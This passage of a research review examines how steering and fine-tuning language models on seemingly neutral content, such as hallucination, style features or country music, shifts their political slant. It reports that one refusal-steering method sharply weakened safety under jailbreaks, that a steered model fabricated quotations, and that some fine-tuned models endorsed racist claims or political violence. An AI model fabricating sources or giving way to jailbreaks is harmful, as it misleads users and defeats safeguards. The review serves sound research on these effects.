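It isn't clear why steering against hallucination would affect politics. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible explanation but stress that their experiments don't establish this. The opposite shifts in Gemma and Llama fit accidental overlap better than an association that both models learned from similar text. If both had learned to associate accuracy with left-leaning opinions, for example, steering should have moved both left.

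The models are hard to compare, however, because the search chose different layers and strengths for each one. Some of the directions also may not have represented accuracy. One method, contrastive activation addition, subtracts the average activation for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. For hallucinations that contradict a supplied text, the strength that reduced them most was −3 in all three main models, which pushes the model away from the correct examples. Such a direction could be changing how the model answers multiple-choice questions in general, including political ones.

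Steering often failed to reduce hallucination much, even when it had large side effects. The researchers measured success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. For side effects, they took the root mean square of the changes on other tests:

entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (yⱼ' − yⱼ)²)

where yⱼ and yⱼ' are the model's scores on test j before and after steering, and n is the number of tests. Success was smaller than entanglement in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method for hallucination, and in Gemma-2-2B four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average.

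The formula for the entanglement score squares each change, so a 10-point move to the left counts the same as a 10-point move to the right. A developer can use the score to detect that political answers have changed, but not in which direction.

Siu and colleagues also measured political answers after steering for refusal and bias, but their written summary groups political views with moral judgement. Side effects on this combined category were among the largest for every steering purpose, at more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models. Political views again shifted in both directions across models.

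Steering only on relevant prompts reduced the side effects but did not remove them. In this version, steering switched on only when the model's activations were similar enough to a reference direction. This condition worked poorly for demographic bias because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary prompts that steering switched on when it shouldn't have. A similar condition for country music might prevent steering on questions about income tax, if it could distinguish the two subjects.

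### Why the usual checks would miss a change in slant

Side effects on reasoning were below 2% in every model that Siu and colleagues tested. A developer who checked only general ability would have seen almost nothing wrong, even where political answers had moved by 20 points.

Goyal and Daumé argue in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* that most research on steering relies on checks of this limited kind. They say steering should preserve three things: the model's fluency and performance on unrelated tasks, its behaviour on matters closely related to the target, and that related behaviour in unusual conditions, such as when a user tries to trick it. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight checked fluency or general performance, two checked related behaviour, and none checked whether that behaviour persisted in unusual conditions.

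In their own experiment, they tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while still having them refuse requests that really were dangerous. One of the five methods they tested dealt directly with overlap between directions. They took the direction for mistaken refusals, removed the part that lay along the direction for justified refusals, and ablated what was left.

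In Llama-8B-Instruct, this raised compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 93% in one test and lowered the general-knowledge score by only one point. The safety score on harmful requests dropped slightly, from 97% to 94%. But when the requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the method lowered the safety score from 55% to 30%. In three other models, it lowered the score under jailbreaks by between 9 and 12 points. The other four methods also made every model more vulnerable.

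This matters for an obvious way of preventing collateral steering. A researcher could remove the partisan part of a country music direction d before using it:

d' = d − (d·w)w

Here the partisan direction w has length 1, and steering with d' leaves the partisan score unchanged at that layer. The refusal experiment suggests that a fix like this could pass ordinary tests and still fail on unusual prompts. The political equivalent of a jailbreak might be a question in charged language or a user who states their party affiliation. This is a guess, because Goyal and Daumé's main results don't include a political measure.

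### Steering with a style feature

Tam came closer to testing a neutral feature by steering Llama 3.1 8B with single features from the SAE trained on congressional tweets. Two of the features had political content, and Tam classed the other three as stylistic. Tam added each feature's direction, and the full partisan direction for comparison, at layer 18 with strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 while the model completed 12 prompts on political, scientific and everyday subjects. Tam tested the model from before and after alignment training and collected 360 texts from each version.

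The table shows how far steering along each direction at a strength of 6 moved the partisan score. Positive numbers are shifts towards the Republican end. The last column gives the overlap with the partisan direction that each shift implies, on a scale where the full partisan direction's overlap with itself is 1.

| Direction | Tam's category | Shift in score | Implied overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
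| Full partisan direction | comparison | 12.00 | 1.00 |
| Attacks on Biden (9036) | policy | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| Progressive legislation (19268) | policy | −1.28 | −0.11 |
| Energy, taxes and spending (25717) | style | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| Institutional voice (9202) | style | −1.16 | −0.10 |
| Formal, numbered format (32143) | style | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Two of the three style features moved the score almost as far as the policy features. One of the two concerns energy, taxes and spending, which are not neutral subjects. The other, institutional voice, is a better example of a style. The clearest example is the feature for a formal, numbered format, which moved the score only about a third as much as the policy features.

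Steering changes the score by α(d·w), whatever the prompt or model version, so averaging over 12 prompts adds nothing. As Tam makes clear, the shifts in the table aren't really experimental results. Anyone with the two directions, d and w, could have calculated them without generating any text.

The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Adding six units of a direction of length 1 should move the score along that direction by 6, but the table lists 12 for the full partisan direction, so its scores seem to be twice as large as they should be. For feature 32143, Tam reports an overlap of 0.027, which would give a shift of 0.16, or 0.32 with the doubling, but the table lists 0.44.

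The discrepancy may arise because the 0.027 comes from the feature's original direction, while the steering used a version rescaled to length 1. The numbers would match if the original length were about 0.74. But Tam defines overlap using directions of length 1, so this may not be the reason. If the table is right, the overlap is about 0.037 instead of 0.027. That is a little over twice the size typical of two random directions in this model, but still far below the overlap of the other four features.

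The model's text is more informative than the score. Before alignment training, steering with a policy feature changed what the model wrote about political subjects. It called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when Tam amplified the feature for attacks on Biden, and called them a moral imperative when Tam amplified the progressive legislation feature. After alignment training, the model described the programmes in neutral terms with either feature amplified. Steering did not change the model's advice on cooking a steak, either before or after alignment training.

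The aligned model's answers still differed. With the Republican feature, it wrote that the diversity programmes aimed to create a workplace that respects employees' differences. With the Democratic feature, it wrote that they addressed historical and systemic barriers facing marginalised groups. Tam calls this a subtle shift in framing. It could be a small political effect or ordinary variation between texts. Finding out would require many more prompts and a systematic way of scoring the answers.

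Tam concludes that alignment training cut the causal link between partisan directions and the text the model writes. The examples support this for single features, but the general claim is too strong, because the same aligned model recommended different cities when Tam steered it along the full partisan direction. Each policy feature has an overlap of only about 0.12 with that direction, so steering a single feature may have moved the model too little along it.

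If steering with the numbered format or institutional voice made the model's text more partisan before alignment training, that would be direct evidence of collateral steering by a style feature. Tam prints steered examples only for the two policy features. The style features' effect on the score shows that they overlap with politics at one layer, but not whether they change what the model writes.

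### Dates, places and musical genres

Anthropic's experiment included some features with no obvious connection to party politics. In the appendix, Durmus lists one for Asian food and restaurants, one for Asian countries and culture, and one for American history, culture and values. Others represent agreement, empathy and refusal. Anthropic ran its tests on all 29 features, so it may well have measured how the Asian food feature affected answers about immigration. But Durmus describes the appendix's political charts as covering "various ideological features", and gives no political figures for food or culture in the written results.

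Siu and colleagues steered general behaviours and Tam steered features of congressional tweets, so neither study fills this gap. The experiments therefore give good evidence that steering on one political subject can change answers on another, and some evidence that steering for a non-political behaviour can change them too. None of them reports a measured change in slant from steering a feature for a date, a place or a musical genre.

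The subject of a feature may be a poor guide to how much steering it changes a model's politics. Avoiding false statements is not obviously partisan, yet in the hallucination results, steering for it produced shifts of around 20 points in some combinations, similar in size to the abortion feature's effect on immigration answers. A feature further from politics, such as country music, therefore may not necessarily have a smaller effect than one about abortion.

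If amplifying an SAE's country music feature left a model's political answers unchanged, the reason might be that the steering barely worked. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple methods steered models better than SAEs did. The researcher would first have to show that amplifying the feature made the model write more about country music, and then repeat the test with a direction built from contrasting examples. The test would also need several models, since Gemma and Llama moved in opposite directions when Siu and colleagues steered them for the same purpose.

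## Steering or removing a partisan direction

A researcher can also steer a partisan direction and observe how the model's answers to neutral questions change. Tam did this in *The Amplifying Mirror*, the source of the two lists of recommended cities. The strength of that evidence depends on how Tam found the partisan direction and what Tam compared the steered answers with.

### Finding the direction

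Tam saved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the last token of each congressional tweet and trained a separate probe at every layer. Tam scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and ended at about 0.945. From layer 14 on, probes trained on different portions of the tweets pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 or more.

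Tam chose layer 18 for steering. The direction had only just stabilized at layer 14, and a change at the last layer would leave no later layers to turn it into different text. The AUC at layer 18 is 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests each probe on tweets left out of its training. The cross-validated figure is fairer, but it could still be too high if tweets by the same politician appeared in both the training and test sets.

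Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gives a much worse direction, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. The gap could also arise because a probe learns to avoid noisy dimensions, which a difference of averages doesn't do.

Suppose the parties' averages differ by 1 unit on each of two numbers, which have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A probe along the difference of averages weights both numbers equally and gets an AUC of about 0.56. The best probe almost ignores the first number and gets about 0.76, even though the parties' averages differ along a single line. So the direction that detects party best may not be the one that changes the model's text most.

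### Pushing the model left and right

Tam steered the model on 150 prompts about contested issues, with pushes 15–30% as long as the activation. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive insurance for every American when pushed left, and with text calling the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. On the minimum wage, its output cited the Economic Policy Institute when pushed left and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, when pushed right.

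The model also made up evidence. When steered to the right at the lowest strength, it quoted Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, predicting a tax increase of 20–30%, but Tam could not trace the quotation. One answer from the ablation experiment also had an invented byline, so the model can fabricate sources without being steered towards either party.

Two of the five contested examples in *The Neutral Mask* don't follow the expected pattern, although Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable. On repealing Obamacare, steering left and steering right both produced arguments against repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea associated mainly with Democrats, steering left produced a warning against it attributed to Barack Obama, while steering right produced a complaint about Trump and an argument that expansion would be constitutional. Tam acknowledges that amplification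 sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and the reverse, but doesn't say how often.

How Tam scaled the pushes might explain some of these reversals. *The Amplifying Mirror* describes each push as a share of the activation's length, but also as scaled to the activation's existing component along the partisan direction. If the sign of that component affected the push, a "rightward" push could move an activation on the Democratic side further left.

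### Five questions without politics

Tam also steered the model on five questions with no explicit political content, all at a strength of 15%.

| Question | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| What does the American Dream mean today? | A book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, and the brutal treatment of people of colour | *The Federalist Radio Hour*, and a book about what unites the country |
| Best US locations to move to | Austin, Portland, Denver, Seattle | Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City, Tulsa |
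| Biggest challenge for young people | Social media, mental health, climate change, economic uncertainty | Access to affordable housing, good education and jobs that pay a living wage |
| What car to buy | Honda CR-V | Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Prius, among others |
| Best energy source for a home | Electricity, natural gas, solar | Electricity, natural gas, solar |

Tam counts the first three answers as changed and the last two as unaffected. Tam suggests that the partisan direction matters when a question is culturally loaded. The steering doesn't depend on the question's subject, so any such selectivity must come from the layers after layer 18.

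The pattern has exceptions, though. The answers about young people differ, but without labels a reader might struggle to match them to parties. The car answers differ too. The model mentioned a Tesla and a Prius when pushed to the right, although Lee and colleagues found that Democrats mention electric cars more. The two answers about home energy are almost identical, even though the topic has political associations in the United States.

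The cities fit the partisan explanation better, but the model ranked them by affordability when steered to the right, and a list of cheap American cities might look much the same without any political influence.

Tam reports no blind scoring and no comparison with random directions, and doesn't show the unsteered answers to these five questions. The unsteered model may already have recommended Austin and Denver, in which case only the rightward push changed the answer. A random push of the same size might also have changed the list. Readers who know which push produced which answer will tend to see politics in the difference. Even if a blind judge had matched all three changed pairs correctly, that would be weak evidence, because someone guessing would do the same one time in eight.

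The examples support the claim that, after steering along this direction, a neutral answer can change in a way that fits partisan stereotypes. They can't establish how often this happens or that the direction's political content causes it.

### Removing the direction

Ablating the partisan direction had uneven results. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biography, and its answer on a $15 minimum wage mentioned both higher pay and possible job losses. But it called Medicare for All a step back for patient care, which is a conservative argument, and predicted that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis, which is a liberal one. Tam also classes the answer on the Supreme Court as left-leaning, although it described court packing as "a disaster for American democracy". That argument came mainly from Republicans in 2020, so a blind judge would have been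 useful here too.

Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean, and more than one could be true:

- The model may lean left throughout its weights, so that no single direction contains the lean.
- Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which ablation removed only one.
- Later layers may rebuild the signal from information stored elsewhere, as may have happened when Wong and colleagues removed the features for English.

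A general left lean can't explain the conservative answer on Medicare for All. The other two explanations could account for leans in both directions, and both are testable. If partisanship occupies several dimensions, a new probe trained after the ablation should find another partisan direction. If later layers rebuild the signal, ablating the direction at every layer from 18 onwards should work better than ablating it once.

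Ablation may also have changed the model's answers very little. It sets the partisan score to zero, and the aligned model's average score in *The Neutral Mask* was only 0.169, so a typical ablation would move the activation by about 0.17 units. If the activation had a length of 10, Tam's weakest push would move it by 1.5 units, about nine times as far.

### Why single features left the same model balanced

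When Tam steered this aligned model with single SAE features, its text stayed balanced. Tam concluded that alignment training had cut the link between partisan directions and the model's output. The stance reversals in *The Amplifying Mirror* may not contradict this result, because the two interventions differed in size and direction.

Tam's strongest push with the feature for attacks on Joe Biden moved the activation only 0.73 units along the partisan direction and 5.96 units perpendicular to it. A push along the partisan direction itself, equal to 15% of the activation's length, moves it more than 0.73 units if the activation is longer than about 5 units.

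Size can't fully explain the difference, because the same single-feature pushes made the model's text partisan before alignment training. The results are compatible if alignment training left some of the link in place but made a stronger push necessary to change the text.

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* suggests how a model's last layers could keep the effect of steering out of its answer. The researchers read off which words each layer of Mistral-7B favoured when the model judged the social impact of taxing the rich to help the poor. After the model was steered to the right, the layers came to favour "negative", but the last two switched to "subject", which can begin a reply that the question is subjective. The steering had changed the model's internal lean, and stronger steering might bring that lean into the answer.

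The two experiments may also have used different prompt formats. In *The Neutral Mask*, the unsteered model responded to "Medicare for All would" as an assistant would, by describing the proposal. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, even the ablated model continued the sentence, and several other answers read like the opening of a news article or podcast description. If Tam left out the formatting that normally marks a user's message, the habit of giving balanced answers, learned in alignment training, may have been weaker even before ablation.

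A direct comparison would help settle this. Tam steered the aligned model along the full partisan direction as a control in the later experiment, but printed none of the resulting text.

### Steering through attention heads

Experiments on attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens, provide stronger evidence that political steering works. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) studied Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They prompted the models to write statements in the voice of 552 US politicians and trained a probe on each head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology based on votes in Congress.

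Predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the politicians' real scores. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was about 0.15. A probe could do well just by picking up what the model had memorised about famous names, so they also applied the probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets. Combining the best 32 heads still gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant.

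The researchers then steered between 16 and 96 attention heads at a time while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine contested issues. GPT-4o rated each essay from its text alone, with no information about the direction of steering. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters from across the political spectrum.

When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that strength accounted for roughly 37%, 16% and 15% of the variation in slant. Steering did change slant, but a single steered essay could easily fail to show it.

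The effect of steering also depended on which layers the heads were in. In Llama 2, steering heads in layers 1–21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in layers 22–32 gave −0.022. This supports Tam's decision to avoid the last layers and serves as a partial control, since disturbing the late heads was not enough to shift the model's politics.

Kim and colleagues tested no neutral questions, but they found that steering changed more than the model's stance. Steering left made essays on some issues much longer, especially gun control and climate change. Kim and colleagues also gave Llama 2 a summary of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear energy. In the printed examples, the model supported the law whichever way it was steered, but steering left led it to mention climate change and marginalised communities, while steering right led it to mention energy security and dependence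 on Russia and China. A yes-or-no question would have missed this difference. Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* extends the method to three other tasks, but these are also political, and one is detecting political bias.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which makes their results easier to compare with Tam's. They steered with the difference between average activations on liberal and conservative texts, because earlier research had found this more effective than a probe's weights. They applied it to 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total, and gave the model the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test with 11 wordings of the prompt.

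In English, steering moved the model's position towards the intended side with every wording. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment training stopped partisan directions from affecting the model's output. However, the test was forced-choice, so the model could not write the balanced text that Tam observed.

The directions came from English texts, but they also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Some of these shifts are less convincing than the English ones because many answers became unusable. At the main strength, steering to the left raised the average number of unusable Turkish answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, while steering to the right left almost none. In Romanian, the larger increase came from steering to the right, which raised the average from 2.9 to 25.6. The Turkish political position after steering to the left is therefore calculated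 from fewer than half of the answers, and is weak evidence of how the model would have responded to the rest.

### Separate directions for separate issues

If one partisan direction mixes several subjects, researchers could try to find a narrower direction for each. Attempts so far mostly separate political subjects from each other, but the same methods might in principle separate politics from country music.

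*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* replaces the single left–right scale with four: equality against markets, global against national interests, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. It uses four because "left" and "right" can combine positions that don't always go together. France's National Front, for example, is popularly described as far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. The researchers took 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write statements about them from both ends of the relevant scale. They used these statements to derive a direction, or concept vector, for each end of each scale in eight open models.

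At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, one method produced vectors for economic equality and authority with a correlation of 0.85, although equality is a left-wing position on these scales and authority is a right-wing one. Steering towards equality at that layer would also steer the model strongly towards authority. At layer 28, the correlation was −0.17.

The improvement probably reflects how the model arranges these concepts as it processes the text, since the researchers used the same method at both layers. The study nonetheless presents it as successful disentanglement. The improvement also appears late in the model, while the researchers did their main steering in layers 15–25 because steering very early or very late layers either distorted the activations or hardly changed them. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no effect from late heads in Llama 2. The layers where political concepts are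 easiest to separate may therefore be poor places to steer.

The steering results are mainly examples, such as answers about inherited wealth that became more critical when the model was steered left and more favourable when it was steered right. To show that the vectors are separate in practice, someone would have to steer the model on economics and measure whether its answers about free speech or abortion stayed the same.

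### Subtracting one subject from another

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tried subtraction. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the parts of an activation associated with a concept and shrinks the rest. Its formula is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

Here R summarises how strongly example sentences about the concept activate each direction, I is the identity matrix, and a controls how much the conceptor lets through. The conceptor multiplies the activation along a direction by σ/(σ + a⁻²), where σ is the average squared size of the examples along that direction. This factor is close to 1 when σ is large and close to 0 when σ is small. A conceptor can therefore represent a concept that occupies many dimensions.

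To isolate abortion from LGBTQ rights, the researchers combined the abortion conceptor with the opposite of the LGBTQ one, I − C. Suppose the abortion conceptor multiplies some direction by p and the LGBTQ conceptor multiplies it by q. The combination multiplies it by

1 / (1/p + 1/(1 − q) − 1)

If p and q are both 0.9, the direction belongs to both subjects. The result is about 0.10, so the combination nearly removes the direction. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the direction belongs mainly to abortion and the result is 0.82.

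The sets of directions for abortion and LGBTQ rights overlapped by about 0.50 in Gemma-2-2B, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave the model 300 multiple-choice questions about matters such as the government's top priority. Each question had one option about abortion, one about LGBTQ rights, one about both and one about neither. Subtracting the LGBTQ conceptor raised the average probability of the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22.

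Much of the leakage remains, since the LGBTQ-only option kept about 71% of its original probability. The abortion conceptor alone had raised the probability of the abortion-only option to 0.25, and subtraction added only 0.02. Because the researchers report the best setting for each method, a gain that small could come partly from the search for good settings.

Their other test is closer to removing politics from a neutral feature. They tried to steer towards sentiment (positive or negative emotional tone) while subtracting political leaning. This raised the probability of the sentiment-only option from 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the sentiment conceptor alone, but the politics-only option stayed near its original 0.28. Most of the gain came from the neutral option, which fell from 0.20 to 0.12.

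These tests measure which subject the model chooses, not which side it takes. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tested a conceptor meant to strengthen political content in general, which they built from equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning sentences. It raised the share of left-leaning choices from 70% to 84% and eliminated neutral ones. If the model had only become more decisive, with its neutral choices splitting in the same ratio as the rest, the left-leaning share would have reached about 76%. Right-leaning choices instead fell from 22% to about 16%, so an intervention designed to favour neither side moved the model to the left.

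## Fine-tuning on music, economics and sports

The steering experiments did not test country music, but researchers have fine-tuned a model to express a liking for country music and then asked it about crime and education. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples and changes its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its activations. Like a test of collateral steering, the experiment pushes a model towards neutral-looking content and measures the political slant of its answers on other topics.

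The mathematics is similar too. Let L be the training loss, which is low when the model gives the training answers a high probability, and let s be the model's slant on an unrelated question. A small training step changes the weights by −η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. The slant then changes by approximately

Δs ≈ −η(∇L·∇s)

The dot product ∇L·∇s plays the same role in fine-tuning as the overlap d·w does in steering. If ∇L·∇s is zero, a small step towards the training answers leaves the political answer almost unchanged. But steering uses a single chosen direction d, whereas ∇L depends on everything in the training examples, including their genre, tone, answer length and habit of stating a preference. Fine-tuning can therefore show that learning some content changes a model's slant, but not which feature is responsible.

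### A model that likes country music

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. One experiment used 100 questions about music, such as which song to play on a long drive. One copy of the model learned answers that favoured country music, and another learned answers to the same questions that favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. The answers didn't mention parties, politicians or policies. Other copies learned right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers to 200 technical questions about economics, all written in dry academic prose.

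The researchers then asked each model several hundred questions on other subjects. A GPT-4.1 judge rated the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), with 0.5 as neutral. For a prompt p, the shift is

Δ(p) = s̄(p, fine-tuned) − s̄(p, original)

where s̄ is the average rating over repeated answers. A negative number is a shift to the right. The table shows the average shift in each category.

| Category | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Country | Pop, indie and hip-hop |
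|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.27 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Moral reasoning | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.16 | +0.17 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.18 | +0.14 |
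| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.25 | +0.12 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.11 |
| Average | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.22 | +0.15 |

Every shift in the table is statistically significant. The country music model moved further on criminal justice and education than on cultural taste, the category closest to its training. It also moved right on everyday subjects, by 0.18 on daily life and 0.13 on work and study, though its shift of 0.06 on food and drink could be due to chance. The pop, indie and hip-hop model moved significantly left in only three of the eight everyday categories.

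As a negative control, Graham and colleagues used 46 prompts about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. On these prompts, the right-leaning economics model moved 0.02 to the right and the left-leaning one moved 0.05 to the left. These small shifts make it unlikely that training made every answer sound political.

The judge had instructions to look for implicit signals, including an answer's tone towards tradition, so a folksy voice alone might have earned a conservative rating. But the country model also shifted right on questionnaires that don't need a judge. On the Political Compass, the original GPT-4.1 scored −8.4 on the economic scale and −8.1 on the social scale, far into the libertarian left. The country model scored +3.4 and +6.1, on the authoritarian right. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters to parties, GPT-4.1's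 agreement with the Greens fell from 86% to 18% after country music training. Its agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, rose from 24% to 89%.

Graham and colleagues also used OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 survey questions put to Americans. They measured how closely a model's answers matched those of Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the same measure for Republicans. The original model scored +0.05, slightly closer to Democrats. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics lowered the score slightly, to +0.01, and fine-tuning on left-leaning economics raised it slightly, to +0.07. Country music lowered it more, to −0.06. Most of that drop came from the match with Democrats, which fell from 0.71 to 0.62, while the match with Republicans rose from 0.66 to 0.68.

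These results are the best evidence so far that pushing a model towards a neutral-looking taste can change its politics. However, the training answers contained more than taste. The country model's training answer to a question about what to play for children recommends Johnny Cash, Willie Nelson, the Beatles and Bach, but it also expresses a moral attitude by praising "lyrics that aren't filthy".

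The answers may also exaggerate the link between country music and conservatism. Claude wrote them in chats with one of the researchers, who was aiming for right-coded and left-coded tastes. Six language models from different companies labelled the music answers, along with the options from a forced-choice test, and matched the researchers' labels 92% of the time. Language models evidently share the association, but this doesn't show how many country fans hold conservative views. Fine-tuning on text by real fans might have a weaker effect.

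The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so the significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

### How much of the shift is political?

Fine-tuning on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by an average of 0.05, from about 0.58 to 0.53, which is closer to neutral. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, it moved the model from −8.4 to −3.5, slightly further than the right-leaning answers did (−4.0). Much of the right-leaning model's shift on that test may therefore have come from learning to discuss economics academically. That explanation doesn't work for the country model, because its average rating of about 0.36 is well past neutral.

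Rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in the usual tone of a chat assistant, while keeping the same arguments, reduced the average shift from 0.20 to 0.13.

Fine-tuning on market-oriented answers to 62 questions about business and finance also moved the model about 0.14 to the right. Fine-tuning on 50 workplace answers that stressed inclusion and systemic causes moved it 0.15 to the left, though these answers are much closer to politically contested content than a preference for Johnny Cash is.

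Some of the fine-tuned models also endorsed racist or conspiratorial claims, or expressed openness to political violence. On prompts designed to elicit extreme right-wing views, the average extremity rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.14 to 0.64 after country music training. It also rose to 0.29 both after training on pop, indie and hip-hop and after training on balanced economics, so part of the increase after country music training is probably a general loss of restraint. All the models trained on music or economics scored within one percentage point of the original on a test of school mathematics, so the training had not broken them.

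Graham and colleagues trained one model on 150 answers in the voice of a classical-music snob and another on answers that celebrated popular taste. The popular-taste model moved left by an average of 0.16. The classical model moved right by an average of only 0.03, because shifts in different categories partly cancelled out. It moved 0.19 right on relationships, but 0.08 left on the environment and 0.10 left on non-Western politics. The researchers point out that a snobbish music professor isn't clearly a right-wing figure. The model may have responded to the kind of person the answers suggested as well as to their subject.

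Economics training even affected how often models chose right over left as a physical direction. Graham and colleagues asked the models 160 forced-choice questions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose right 45% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose it 47–49% of the time, and models trained on left-leaning economics chose it 36–38% of the time. The right-leaning models also chose starboard, the right-hand side of a ship, 58–62% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model.

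The choice between east and west stayed at 50% in every model. The researchers suggest that the effect is a shallow word association, since "right" names both a direction and a political side. This resembles the neuron that promoted "John" for both a hacking program and a Gospel author. But since all seven models gave the same 50% result, something else, such as the order of the options, may have determined those answers.

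### Examples in a prompt, a smaller model and diluted data

Fine-tuning might create a link between economics and other political subjects, or strengthen one the model already has. To find out which, Graham and colleagues used few-shot prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training questions with their answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

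On new economics questions, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples shifted the model 0.21 to the right, compared with 0.26 after fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples shifted it 0.17 to the left, compared with 0.24. On the ten other categories, left-leaning examples moved the model by about 0.15, three-quarters of the fine-tuning effect, but right-leaning examples moved it by only 0.01.

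The researchers conclude that putting a few examples in a prompt is an inexpensive way to predict the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. The prediction was poor for right-leaning economics: on criminal justice, the examples moved the model 0.07 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it about 0.3 to the right. The few-shot comparison covered classical and popular music but not country, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1 already linked country music to conservative politics strongly enough for a prompt to bring out the link.

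The effects were weaker in Gemma-3 12B, a smaller Google model. Right-leaning economics moved it 0.04 to the right and left-leaning economics 0.09 to the left. Country music moved it 0.04 to the right on average, but it moved right on education (0.15) and cultural taste (0.17) and left on criminal justice (0.07) and non-Western politics (0.10). Its average rating fell from 0.58 to 0.54, still slightly left of neutral, so the result could be a move towards neutrality. All the fine-tuned Gemma models stayed within 0.015 of the original on the negative control.

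A forced-choice test with 159 questions gave a larger effect. Gemma's share of left-coded choices fell from 39% to 12% after training on country music. Random answers would have moved the share towards 50%, so they can't explain the drop. The order of the options might explain part of it, because the right-coded option always came first in the original list of questions. When the researchers also tried the reverse order with GPT-4.1, the shift after training on right-leaning economics shrank from 38 percentage points to 27. They describe no such correction for Gemma.

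Mixing in generic data reduced the political shift but did not eliminate it. Graham and colleagues combined the 200 economics examples with 200 ordinary requests about programming and everyday tasks. The left-leaning model's shift fell by about half, to 0.10, and the model remained significantly to the left of the original in all ten categories. The right-leaning model's shift fell to 0.02 and was significant only on the environment and science. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which right-leaning training has to overcome. They did not try mixing generic data with the music answers.

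### A hundred sports teams

A simpler experiment had a much less orderly result. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each training example paired the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with the name of a team. Terry trained one copy on 98 examples naming teams from coastal US states and the other on 99 naming teams from the South, and predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

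Terry then asked the models nine questions about topics such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties, each with an answer from 0 to 9. Terry read the probabilities of the five most likely answers instead of sampling. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely, and their answers were usually similar to each other.

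Neither model moved consistently to the left or right. Both models' answers showed more support than the original's for the constitutional right to bear arms, a conservative shift, and for abortion, a liberal one. Both occasionally gave support for gay marriage a rating of 1, although the original was almost certain to answer 9.

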